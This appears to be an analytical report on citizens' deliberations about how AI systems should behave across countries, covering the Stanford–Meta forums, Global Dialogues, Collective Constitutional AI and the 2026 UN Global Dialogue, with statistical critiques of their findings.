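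Deliberation also helped people form opinions. In 2023, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among deliberators but stayed at just over 8% in the control group. In 2022, they fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among deliberators and from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. This may be the most useful thing a forum does for people who have never had reason to think about how a chatbot should behave.

Goyal and colleagues' evidence on what persuades people comes from the American deliberation on political and climate reform, held with 38 colleges and universities in 2021. When the statements in a discussion were one step more supportive on a three-step scale, the group's average opinion rose by 1.6 points out of 10. It rose by 1.2 among members who hadn't spoken on that subject, so listening may persuade people. The event had no control group, and people's opinions may have shaped what they said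 rather than the other way round. The researchers couldn't match transcripts to survey questions in the multi-country forums, so it is still unknown whether the same sort of argument works in Brazil and in Germany.

### Later forums on agents and AI glasses

Two more forums took place in November 2025, both with participants from India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the first, on AI agents, as an industry-wide effort with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The forum's 503 participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial matters. They became more open to these uses when they could, for instance, approve an action before the agent completed it.

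According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents, as people had in 2024. They wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of inferring it from their location or language. This preference is sensible, because an agent that guessed from location would treat a Tamil Christian in Delhi as a typical resident of Delhi. Similarly, both groups in the Inclusive.AI vote gave more tokens to tracking a user's preferences than to using additional information about the user.

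In their announcements, neither Stanford nor Meta mentions a control group for this forum or gives numbers for the proposals. The phrase "culturally tailored" does not specify what an agent should do in the hardest cases. Most people would be happy for an agent to know about local holidays, but many fewer might want it to refuse a question about contraception because their neighbours disapprove.

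The second forum concerned AI wearables, mainly glasses that can see and record what the wearer sees. Meta lists 550 participants, of whom 319 were in the United States. These are some of the American results, with averages on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I control when the glasses process and capture | 7.95 | 8.59 | 72.5% | 85.5% |
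| The glasses choose what to capture but ask me first | 5.57 | 5.61 | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The glasses always watch and capture by themselves | 3.12 | 2.35 | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Workplaces and schools decide about use there | 6.53 | 7.83 | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Governments decide about use in public | 4.05 | 4.25 | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| No rules for use in public | 4.24 | 3.20 | 35.8% | 24.3% |

The averages are a better guide to persuasion than the percentages. Support for glasses that ask first rose by almost five points, but opposition also rose by 3.5 because undecided people had made up their minds, so the average hardly moved. Support for letting governments decide rose by seven points, but the change in the average could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The rise in optimism across the nine countries might also be partly due to undecided people making up their minds.

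Participants most wanted to control the glasses themselves, and their views were much the same when the organisers asked them to imagine a world ten years on in which such glasses are common. They worried about strangers who don't want to be recorded, but were sympathetic to automatic processing for disabled people, who might otherwise have to keep granting permission to find out what is around them. This is similar to the Be My AI dispute. The participants were mostly sighted and were thinking about privacy in general, yet they recognised that the usual rule might be unfair to a blind user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab doesn't report a vote on that exception, so it's unclear how many participants agreed with it.

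The wearables forum did have a control group, which resembled the participants in age, gender, education and type of area, and initially held similar opinions on all but two proposals. But the published changes are again for participants only, without the control group's changes subtracted. The forum probably caused much of the large shifts, such as the 1.3-point rise for workplace and school rules, but the smaller ones might have happened without it.

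### Global Dialogues

Participants in Global Dialogues interact little, because they vote on one another's views but don't hold a conversation. Someone may change her mind after reading an argument from a stranger in another country, but participants don't have to answer one another's objections. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, describes the results as considered judgements after exposure to trade-offs, disagreement and collective reasoning. That description is generous for a session of at most an hour, and the published results include no before-and-after figures to show whether anyone reconsidered.

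Results for individual countries in the ninth round are also imprecise, because it averaged only 16 people per country. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the margin of error on a 50% result would be about 25 points either way, so an evenly split country could easily appear to be two to one for or against. Combining countries into regions reduces the margin, but a regional figure mostly reflects whichever countries had the most participants. Covering many countries is still useful, because an idea that appeals to young internet users in dozens of them is less likely to be a local peculiarity.

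In the ninth round, on AI in democratic decisions, the Collective Intelligence Project found that people preferred AI that helps them decide to AI that decides for them. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, and 8.4% wanted another person to do so. Just under a tenth would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place, though 26.6% would let one represent their arguments.

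Opposition was firmer for serious decisions. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. This assumption sets aside the objection that AI makes mistakes, so most of these people evidently object to something else. One popular explanation was that humans should decide because they, unlike the AI, live with the consequences.

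At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with that explanation. Remesh measures agreement by the lowest level of support in any group, so in at least one group as many as 55% didn't agree. At least half of every group agreed with a second explanation, that they need information to be sure of a reasonable decision before they take part. However, only people who had already said that an AI report would make them more likely to participate answered that question, so the result leaves out those whom the report wouldn't have persuaded.

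The Collective Intelligence Project says its 2025 dialogues found common concerns across cultures about fairness and misinformation, and wide support for transparency, explanations and a way to challenge AI decisions. It also says preferences differed by region, culture and experience, but its review gives no regional figures and no example of a value on which regions disagreed. The explanations in the ninth round, with their minimum levels of support, are stronger evidence of agreement than this summary. The project offers no comparable evidence of disagreement.

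The results can also change a lot between rounds. In the 2025 review, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. In the ninth round, 36.6% agreed with a similar statement about elected representatives. Chance can't explain a difference of 21 points between samples of about 1,000 people, but the word "local", the surrounding questions or a different mix of participants might. If answers to two versions of one question can differ by this much, a gap of 20 points between two regions doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in values.

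### The findings side by side

| Value | Countries | Level of agreement | Change after deliberation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users control what AI glasses capture | United States (2025) | 85.5% | Average up 0.6 points out of 10 | Good for the level, weaker for the change |
| Users choose whether an agent remembers them | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey (2024) | Preferred to a default or a single request | No figures in the summaries | Moderate overall, weak for any one country |
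| Agents suit the user's culture | The same five (2024), India and United States (2025) | Preferred to standardised agents | No figures in the summaries | Moderate, as a second forum repeated it |
| Agents seek approval for risky actions | India and United States (2025) | More openness to risky uses with safeguards | No figures in the announcements | Weak to moderate |
| AI never sets a criminal sentence | Up to 69 countries (ninth Global Dialogue) | 70.6% of the whole sample | Not measured | Good for this sample, weak for any country |
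| AI has a positive impact (an attitude, not a value) | Nine countries (2023 to 2025) | 47.2% to 88.7% after deliberation | Up 1 to 12 points | Good for differences between samples, weaker for the change |

Countries differ most in how people feel about AI. Preferences about how it should behave look more alike, with people in very different countries asking to be informed and to keep control. But Stanford publishes optimism for each country, while its summaries describe most preferences only for a forum as a whole. Some of the apparent agreement on values may disappear when researchers compare the countries proposal by proposal.

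### Why countries might differ

Where a difference between countries does appear, culture is only one possible explanation. The 2023 forum is the easiest place to test others, because all four countries discussed the same subject on the same weekend. The ages and education levels here describe the participants themselves, apparently before weighting:

| Country | Positive about AI before | Had used a chatbot | Average age | Some tertiary education |
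|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 62.0% | 38.7 | 22.9% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 64.2% | 46.3 | 54.1% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.7% | 51.6 | Not recorded |
| United States | 49.8% | 59.5% | 47.0 | 68.5% |

Nearly the same percentage of people had tried a chatbot in all four countries, so exposure to AI can't explain the 28-point gap between Brazilians and Americans. Frequent use might explain some of it. Brazilians used chatbots the most, but Germans used them the least and were still more positive than Americans. People who already like AI also have more reason to use it, so the direction of any link is uncertain.

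Age could account for part of the 21-point gap between Brazil and Germany. Only 19% of the Brazilian participants were over 54, compared with 52% of the Germans. If older people in both countries were 20 points less likely than younger people to see AI as positive, which would be a big difference, age would account for about 0.33 × 20, or 6.6, of the 21 points. Weighting probably brought the two samples' ages closer together, which would make age's contribution smaller. Age also can't explain why Americans were less positive than the older Germans.

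Education fits the order of the countries better, at least where there are figures. Education was lowest among the Brazilians, higher among the Spaniards and highest among the Americans, and views became less positive in the same order. However, with only three countries, an unrelated characteristic would match the order this well a third of the time by chance, counting both directions. To learn whether education matters, researchers would have to compare people with and without degrees within each country.

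The wearables forum shows how much the make-up of a sample can matter within one country. Before deliberation, urban Americans rated glasses that always watch and capture by themselves an average of 3.9 out of 10, while rural Americans rated them 2.0. If a half-rural country had the same gap, a sample that was 90% urban would overstate its support by about 0.8 points, roughly as much as support changed after the forum. Online samples in India or Nigeria could easily be that urban, and the error would look like a difference between countries.

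Deliberation may shrink some of these divisions and widen others. The lab found statistically significant differences between urban, suburban and rural participants on ten proposals before deliberation and two afterwards. Significant differences by education rose from one proposal to seven. After the forum, people who had finished only high school gave 5.3 to letting companies decide about glasses at work or school, compared with 4.1 for people with a degree and 1.7 for people who hadn't finished high school. The last group made up only 4.3% of the sample, so its figure is uncertain. These counts also don't prove that the gaps grew or shrank, since a small change can move a gap across the significance threshold.

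Trust in government may explain differences over who should make the rules. American participants doubted their government's motives and competence, and only 38.9% wanted it to decide how people use AI glasses in public, even after deliberating. Yet 80.4% wanted workplaces and schools to set rules on their own premises, so they weren't against rules in general. In a country where people trust the state more than their employer, the same concern for privacy could lead them to prefer government rules to workplace ones. Someone with little faith in politicians might also rate AI highly only by comparison. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 45.8% felt their opinion mattered a little or not at all in the setting most important to them, but the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't report whether these were the people who thought AI could outdo elected representatives. Distrust is hard to measure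 where criticising the government is dangerous, because people may hide it in a survey.

Language usually changes with country, so their effects are hard to separate. The 2024 forum allows one useful comparison, because Nigerians and South Africans must both have deliberated in English. Nigerians were almost 15 points more positive about AI before deliberating, and the gap widened afterwards, which translation can't have caused. But using English might still have skewed the two samples differently. The Nigerians comfortable enough in English to spend hours in discussion may have been wealthier or better educated, relative to their compatriots, than the South Africans were.

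None of these explanations accounts for the pattern alone, and several probably contribute. Stanford already has much of the data needed to explain it better. Researchers could pool the responses and measure how much the gaps between countries shrink when they compare people of the same age, education and experience with AI. They would need to add a question about trust if the surveys lack one. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says Meta is supporting independent researchers to evaluate the forum data, and this analysis would be worth including in their work.

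### The global poll planned in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Stanford's lab and the French organisation Missions Publiques launched a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, which planned a much larger comparison. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives* describes plans for a global deliberative poll and a series of local dialogues in 2025 and 2026, together involving 10,000 people from more than 100 countries. Participants would match their country's population in age, gender and education. The governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had joined the coalition, along with more than 80 civil society organisations, companies and other bodies.

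It is unclear whether the poll took place, and no results seem to have appeared by early October 2026. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its work in this area, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, includes the forums with Meta, the industry-wide forum and a poll in Taiwan, but no global poll from the coalition. The list is undated, so the poll could have taken place without appearing on it. The coalition did hold a smaller event during the summit, a student assembly of nearly 70 people that the École normale supérieure and Yale University organised.

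In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) called for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. The Paris coalition would not meet this standard because governments belong to it. Independence from AI companies would help address a weakness in the existing evidence, since Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum and AI companies were partners in all the later ones.

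Even at full size, with 10,000 people across 100 countries, the Paris plan would have averaged only 100 people per country. That gives a margin of error of about ten points for each country, before allowing for weighting or for people influencing one another in their groups. A sample that size could distinguish Nigeria from South Africa on optimism about AI, but could not detect subtle differences in values. The closest thing to a global poll on technology so far is the lab's 2022 forum with Meta on how to deal with bullying in virtual worlds, which averaged about 200 deliberators in each of 32 countries.

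## What agreement justifies, and who acts on it

Participants in the 2024 Stanford forum, from five countries, wanted to choose for themselves whether an AI agent remembers them. A developer might conclude that it ought to give everyone that choice. The reasoning behind such a conclusion usually goes unstated, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People whom an AI system affects have a claim to help shape it.
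2. Their considered judgements deserve more weight than their unconsidered ones.
3. Deliberations such as Inclusive.AI and the Stanford forums elicit considered judgements well enough to use.
4. Developers should therefore follow the values that groups share, and leave the values that vary between places to local choice.

Besides the three premises, the conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that agreement is a sign that a value is right, or at least gives a developer permission to act on it. The other is that a country or region is the right unit for local choice.

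### Affected people who don't use AI

Hardly anyone denies that people should have some say over a system that affects them, but a system may affect a great many people. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, points out that AI already affects the schooling, jobs and healthcare of people who have no internet connection. In the case of the nurse and the CEO, the affected people include nurses. A man considering nursing may be put off by hundreds of pictures of female nurses, even if he never uses an image generator himself. Inclusive.AI recruited people who used generative AI and didn't seek out nurses.

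Robert Goodin has argued that a strict version of the all-affected principle, as political philosophers call it, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, because we can't tell whom a decision will affect until we know what people will decide.

A sensible reply is that people can have a claim to some say without having a claim to an equal vote. Organisers might invite male nurses to give evidence without polling every nurse in the country. This reply keeps the premise but limits what the studies can support. A vote among chatbot users is good grounds for choosing a setting that mainly affects the user, such as whether an agent remembers her, but much weaker grounds for deciding how an image generator depicts everybody else.

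### Agreement that comes from the briefing

*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) summarises why theorists give considered judgements more weight. On their view, the legitimacy of a collective decision depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it, so adding up preferences isn't enough. Participants need relevant information and a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard. They should aim at the common good and be able to trace the outcome back to their discussion.

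But somebody has to supply the information. Organisers who give everyone the same briefing also give everyone the same omissions, and people in different countries may then agree because they have read the same document. In this invented example, two countries consider whether an image generator should use personal data, and the organisers randomly assign groups to a briefing by the developer or one by a privacy organisation:

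| | Support before | After the developer's briefing | After the privacy group's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 68% | 25% |
| Country B | 60% | 72% | 46% |
| Gap | 20 points | 4 points | 21 points |

In a study that used only the developer's briefing, the two countries would appear to have converged. The other column shows that they converged on the developer's case, and that they disagree again when someone else writes the briefing. An advisory committee, such as the one that checks Stanford's materials, can remove obvious bias but can't show how far the result depends on the briefing. Random assignment to different briefings would show this, and it isn't especially expensive, since participants already meet in separate groups. A developer would have much better reason to follow a value that participants supported under both briefings.

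Organisers can also create agreement when they write up the results. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they were, and imagines a healthcare consultation in which a split between rural clinics and urban hospitals is summarised as broad support for healthcare infrastructure. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe how Remesh, one of the teams that OpenAI funded, used a language model to summarise the statements with the least disagreement and draft policies from them, which participants later voted on. If organisers set disputed matters aside early, they will find plenty of agreement at the end.

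Another funded project, Generative Social Choice, avoided some of this by producing a set of statements to represent people with different views. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. That is an impressive result for representing people, but somebody still has to resolve the disagreement. Lazar and Manuali think language models can help public debate outside formal institutions, but would keep them out of formal democratic decisions, where people with competing interests need a fair and transparent procedure.

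### Preferences adapted to disadvantage

People can stop wanting what they don't expect to get. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that this makes satisfaction a poor measure of how well deprived people are doing. Deliberation may not correct the problem if everyone in the group has stopped wanting the same things.

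Sharma and colleagues report that Global South participants tolerated pictures that weren't entirely accurate. These participants may care less about accuracy, or they may be so used to software that other people designed for their own use that they no longer expect it to portray their country accurately. A developer who assumed the first explanation could use their tolerance to justify continuing to give them a worse product.

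This objection lets outsiders overrule whatever disadvantaged people say, on the grounds that they would say something else if they were better off. Outsiders are often wrong about that. Moats and Ganguly ran a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT's quiz questions would be too Western, and asked whether a sentence about a quick brown fox was a problem for Indian pupils. A teacher said it wasn't. At the researchers' request, ChatGPT then produced a sentence about the festival of Durga Puja, and the teachers laughed. Moats and Ganguly couldn't tell whether the teachers found the new sentence charming or clumsy. One teacher had a more practical worry, that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes for the whole country, pupils would learn to predict the questions.

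Developers could treat requests and concessions differently, because low expectations could plausibly explain why people accept something worse than others get. Low expectations can't explain why blind people ask for fuller descriptions of photographs, since they would lead people to ask for less. Researchers can test whether low expectations explain a concession by changing what participants believe is possible. They could show half of a group in Bangladesh an image generator that depicts Bangladesh well and the other half the usual one, then ask both how much inaccuracy they would tolerate. If the first half tolerated much less, the other half's tolerance was probably resignation.

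### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Agreement between groups is evidence that they are right only if they reached their views separately and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose five groups answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely to be correct at the outset, and each group has a 60% chance of finding the correct one. If they work independently and all give the same answer, the chance that it is correct is:

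0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88

If all five groups copied their answer from the same briefing, the chance that it is right stays at 60%, because four of the groups add no information. If a common prejudice leaves each group with only a 40% chance of being right, a unanimous answer is 88% likely to be wrong by the same formula. Many societies assume that nursing is women's work, so agreement across countries about the nurse is less reassuring than agreement about whether an agent should remember its user, a question on which there is no such tradition.

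Some questions about values may have no correct answer. Agreement could still matter there as a kind of permission, because a developer has to choose something and can defend the choice to those who dislike it by pointing to a fair process. But to give that permission, deliberators need some standing to decide for others, however wise they are. The philosopher David Estlund has pointed out that being right doesn't give a person authority over anyone else. A self-selected sample of a few hundred people has little standing, and even a perfect sample would have limited authority. Davies wants affected communities to make decisions at the lowest possible level, but within universal human rights, so a majority couldn't vote away protections that a minority depends on.

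The opposite mistake is to assume that developers can ignore a value that isn't shared. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, criticise public-input projects for merging people's views into a single list and leaving little room for conflicting ones. The rules that former prisoners wrote for their own chatbot show what such a list can miss. CIP explains that therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what clients tell them, so ordinary advice to talk to a therapist can get somebody into trouble. Outside experts and most of the public would probably not have thought of this, and a rule that matters to one person in several hundred could easily fail a test of support across every group. Broad agreement is a good reason to adopt a rule, but developers who reject a rule that a particular group needs should have a better reason than a lack of broad support.

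### Should the default nurse depend on the country?

Sharma and colleagues write that Global South participants considered it accurate to depict a nurse as a woman. If people in one country accept that depiction, should DALL·E draw a woman by default when someone there asks for a nurse?

Acceptance isn't much support for such a default. Participants gave the current model few of their tokens, so they evidently wanted something to change. "Accurate" doesn't mean "always a woman" either. Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women and the generator produces four separate pictures for each request:

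| Default | Chance that at least one of the four nurses is a man |
|---|---|
| Always a woman | 0% |
| In proportion to the workforce | 34% |
| Men and women equally often | 94% |

People who want pictures to match the workforce are asking for the middle row, where about one set in three includes a man. The top row misrepresents their country too, since it leaves out the tenth of nurses who are men.

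A national default also favors one side in arguments within the country. Peter and Devlin stress that cultures emerge from debate and aren't fixed. The country will have male nurses, women who run companies, and parents who would like their daughters to see such women. If 70% of people there are content with the stereotype, a default that follows them leaves the other 30% subject to their compatriots' values, as the whole country was to Silicon Valley's.

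Users who are willing to say what they want don't need a national majority or a product team to decide for them. Supporters of a national default can fairly argue that a majority in Dhaka has a better claim than a product team in San Francisco to decide what people in Dhaka see. But a default based on location makes the kind of guess that participants in the 2025 forum on agents objected to. It would also be wrong for a Bangladeshi illustrator working on a British textbook.

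Many users will never state a preference, so the generator needs a default. A mixed default, at least as varied as the workforce and perhaps more so, is the easiest to defend because it doesn't leave anyone out. When a request is explicitly about a real place and time, such as a typical hospital ward in Bangladesh today, local statistics should guide the picture. Other defaults can vary by country with little risk. For example, if nurses wear white in one country and blue in another, nobody loses anything when the generator shows the local uniform. Whether to leave a value to local choice should depend on whether people in that place would be worse off because their neighbours chose differently from them.

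Institutions may often be better placed to choose than countries. A nursing college that wants to recruit men could ask for more men in its pictures, whatever the national default is. CIP's experiments led it to a similar view. It now thinks community rules are most useful for systems whose prompts individuals can't simply change, such as a school district's AI tutors or a hospital's triage tool.

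### Participation without power

Agreement affects an AI system only if somebody who controls the system acts on it. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who said that non-binding exercises such as the OpenAI grants are merely "market research". Many of the teams that Moats and Ganguly spoke to had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan. These impressions come from around half the teams, and Inclusive.AI's team wasn't among them. The teams they spoke to also said that OpenAI had left them free to work as they liked.

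OpenAI's influence over the questions may have mattered more. One team told Moats and Ganguly that the company preferred statements about what an AI should or shouldn't do. Participants therefore mostly supplied rules for a general-purpose model. Few could say what problems they had with AI or whether they wanted it in their schools and workplaces at all, so the votes don't measure support for options that nobody was allowed to propose.

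Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies, who co-chair a symposium on participatory AI, wrote in the Deccan Herald in February 2026 that "Participation without power is performance." They add that companies often consult the public in their home country about products they sell worldwide. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* reports that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich considers this kind of participation costly and the wrong response, and would rather make existing government bodies more democratic. His approach is appealing because governments can enforce their decisions, but it offers little to a Nigerian user of an American chatbot, whose own government may have no leverage over the company and whose interests the American government has no duty to represent.

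The existing studies also shouldn't be binding, because 177 mostly young graduates shouldn't decide how an image generator behaves for users in every country. Advisory results can still have an effect if they enter the documents and tests that developers use. A company can add a rule to the principles it trains a model on, or turn a complaint into a test that future models have to pass. Case Law for AI, another of the funded projects, had participants choose between answers to specific situations, such as a guest who won't leave a flat, and varied details like the location. These answers are easier to train on than a principle like fairness, and they can show that people in two places want different things.

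A reasonable demand, weaker than a veto, is that developers commit in advance to publishing which recommendations they adopt, which they reject, and why. Weinberg's requirement that people be able to trace outcomes back to the deliberation is much the same. This takes little effort and would make it harder to run a consultation purely for show.

### What developers have done with the results

The best-known attempt to put public input into a model is Collective Constitutional AI, the 2023 project in which Americans voted on rules for Claude. Anthropic uses an AI model to judge answers against written principles and trains Claude towards answers that comply, so a rule from the public can directly affect its behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well on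 language and maths.

Those were research models. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models, even though it had acknowledged that the two lists overlapped little. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 documentation for Claude 3 that the added principle encourages respect for disability rights. One principle is not much from a list of 95 ideas, but it concerns an underserved group. The people who voted for it were a cross-section of Americans, most of them presumably not disabled, so majorities will sometimes support a minority's needs if somebody puts them on the list.

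OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response to a ranking exercise, but the exercise involved no discussion. Neither OpenAI nor Meta seems to have publicly attributed a specific change in a model to a deliberation.

CIP's Community Models gave three groups full control over their chatbots' rules. For each question, the chatbot analysed the request against the group's constitution, drafted an answer, checked the draft and revised it. All three groups finished their constitutions but then hardly used the chatbots. CIP concludes that people mostly use AI alone and can get what they want by prompting an ordinary chatbot. A group therefore gains little from controlling a chatbot that its members don't need.

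The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Weval, a platform where people who aren't engineers can write tests for AI models. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Project worked with local organisations to test models on voters' practical questions. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context. In the United States, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias. A related programme in India, Samiksha, has collected over 25,000 queries in 11 languages.

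Tests like these suit underserved groups well, because a failure in Sinhala is a concrete fault that a developer can fix without first settling a philosophical dispute. The Collective Intelligence Project, which lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners, says Weval influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the Project doesn't name a model that changed or say how.

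A more specific example comes from Britain, where the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI in 2025. Teachers ran them with a toolkit, and more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks, including some with additional educational needs. Many stressed the importance of the relationship between pupils and teachers. Davies says the discussions led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. He works for Connected by Data, which lists the exercise among its projects, so here too an organisation is reporting its own success.

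| Process | Reported effect | Who reports it | Did participants talk to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | One principle in later Claude models | Anthropic, Peter and Devlin | No, they wrote statements and voted |
| OpenAI's ranking exercise | Some changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI | No |
| Community Models | Three chatbots, little used | CIP | Mainly statements and votes |
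| Weval | Influence on tuning and releases, no change named | Collective Intelligence Project | In some projects |
| Stanford's forums with Meta | No specific model change named | – | Yes, for hours |
| Classroom discussions in the UK | Changes to government standards | Davies | Yes |

Among the exercises aimed at AI companies, those with the most discussion have had the least visible effect. One likely reason is that companies can use rankings and short rules directly in training, whereas engineers still have to interpret the forums' findings, such as a preference for culturally tailored agents. Protest may have had more effect than any of these exercises, if it was the reason face descriptions returned to Be My AI.

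### The citizens' track and the UN dialogue

If companies can ignore what the public tells them, the public could instead address governments as a group. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In a submission that May, Davies had proposed a "citizens' track" to connect public deliberations around the world to the Dialogue. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a summary of the full proposal, calls these connections "docking points", places in an official process where organisers must hear and consider the results of public deliberations.

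The proposal combines local assemblies with a transnational one. Communities would run the local assemblies themselves, adapting them to their customs and languages, with help from organisations that can reach people who are offline. Davies models the transnational assembly on the Global Citizens' Assembly, which chose 100 people by lottery for a climate assembly linked to the COP30 summit and gave them over 40 hours of learning. He also mentions the Paris coalition's global poll, which he says is still being planned.

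Like the argument at the start of this section, the proposal separates shared values from local ones. Countries would agree on a global minimum standard for AI, and communities could choose their own path above it. Davies bases this on the claim that people across the world who deliberate about AI identify many common hopes and fears. The forums and dialogues support this claim, but they are better evidence of a wish to be informed and keep control than of agreement on any detailed set of rules, so a global minimum based on them would be short.

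The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Here is how the proposal fared:

| What Davies asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Show the results of public deliberations at the Dialogue | Supporters launched the track at a side event on 7 July |
| Choose questions for citizens to discuss before the next Dialogue | Not among the areas of convergence |
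| Include the public in reviewing governments' commitments | Not among the areas of convergence |
| Remove barriers such as visas and funding for groups from poorer countries | Civil society groups were still asking for meaningful participation afterwards |

The abstract of the co-chairs' summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence: AI's promise and risks, the divide in resources between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. The last includes "multistakeholder engagement", which in UN usage normally means involving organised bodies such as companies, universities and charities. A villager with no smartphone isn't a stakeholder in that sense unless an organisation represents her.

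The launch took place at the Geneva Graduate Institute, with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly among the co-organisers (Connected by Data, 2026). On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, supporters discussed the proposal further at the UN's Geneva headquarters. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 people attended, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, acknowledged at the meeting that the process had not yet reached some people. Discussion groups concluded that international AI governance still included affected communities only symbolically, without giving them real agency, and that nobody could see how their input shaped the outcome. The track's organisers now hope to support hundreds of community assemblies.

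The UN has neither adopted the proposal nor ruled it out. Even a full docking point would give citizens limited power, because they would be advising the Dialogue, which itself only advises governments. The Dialogue produces a summary and can't order a company to do anything. The route would at least be independent of AI companies, provided the organisers don't rely on one for money.

Kapoor and Davies suggest a stronger tool, the social audit, which India's government has already built into some of its welfare schemes. The public helps check whether officials did what they were supposed to, and the Right to Information Act gives citizens access to the records. A similar audit for AI would let people who took part in a deliberation check what a developer or ministry did with their recommendations, with a legal right to the documents. They would have no control over the original decision,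 but could prove much more easily that a promise had been broken.

The UN has scheduled the next Dialogue for May 2027 in New York. Its agenda will show whether citizens' assemblies get a formal place in the programme or are again held as a side event nearby.
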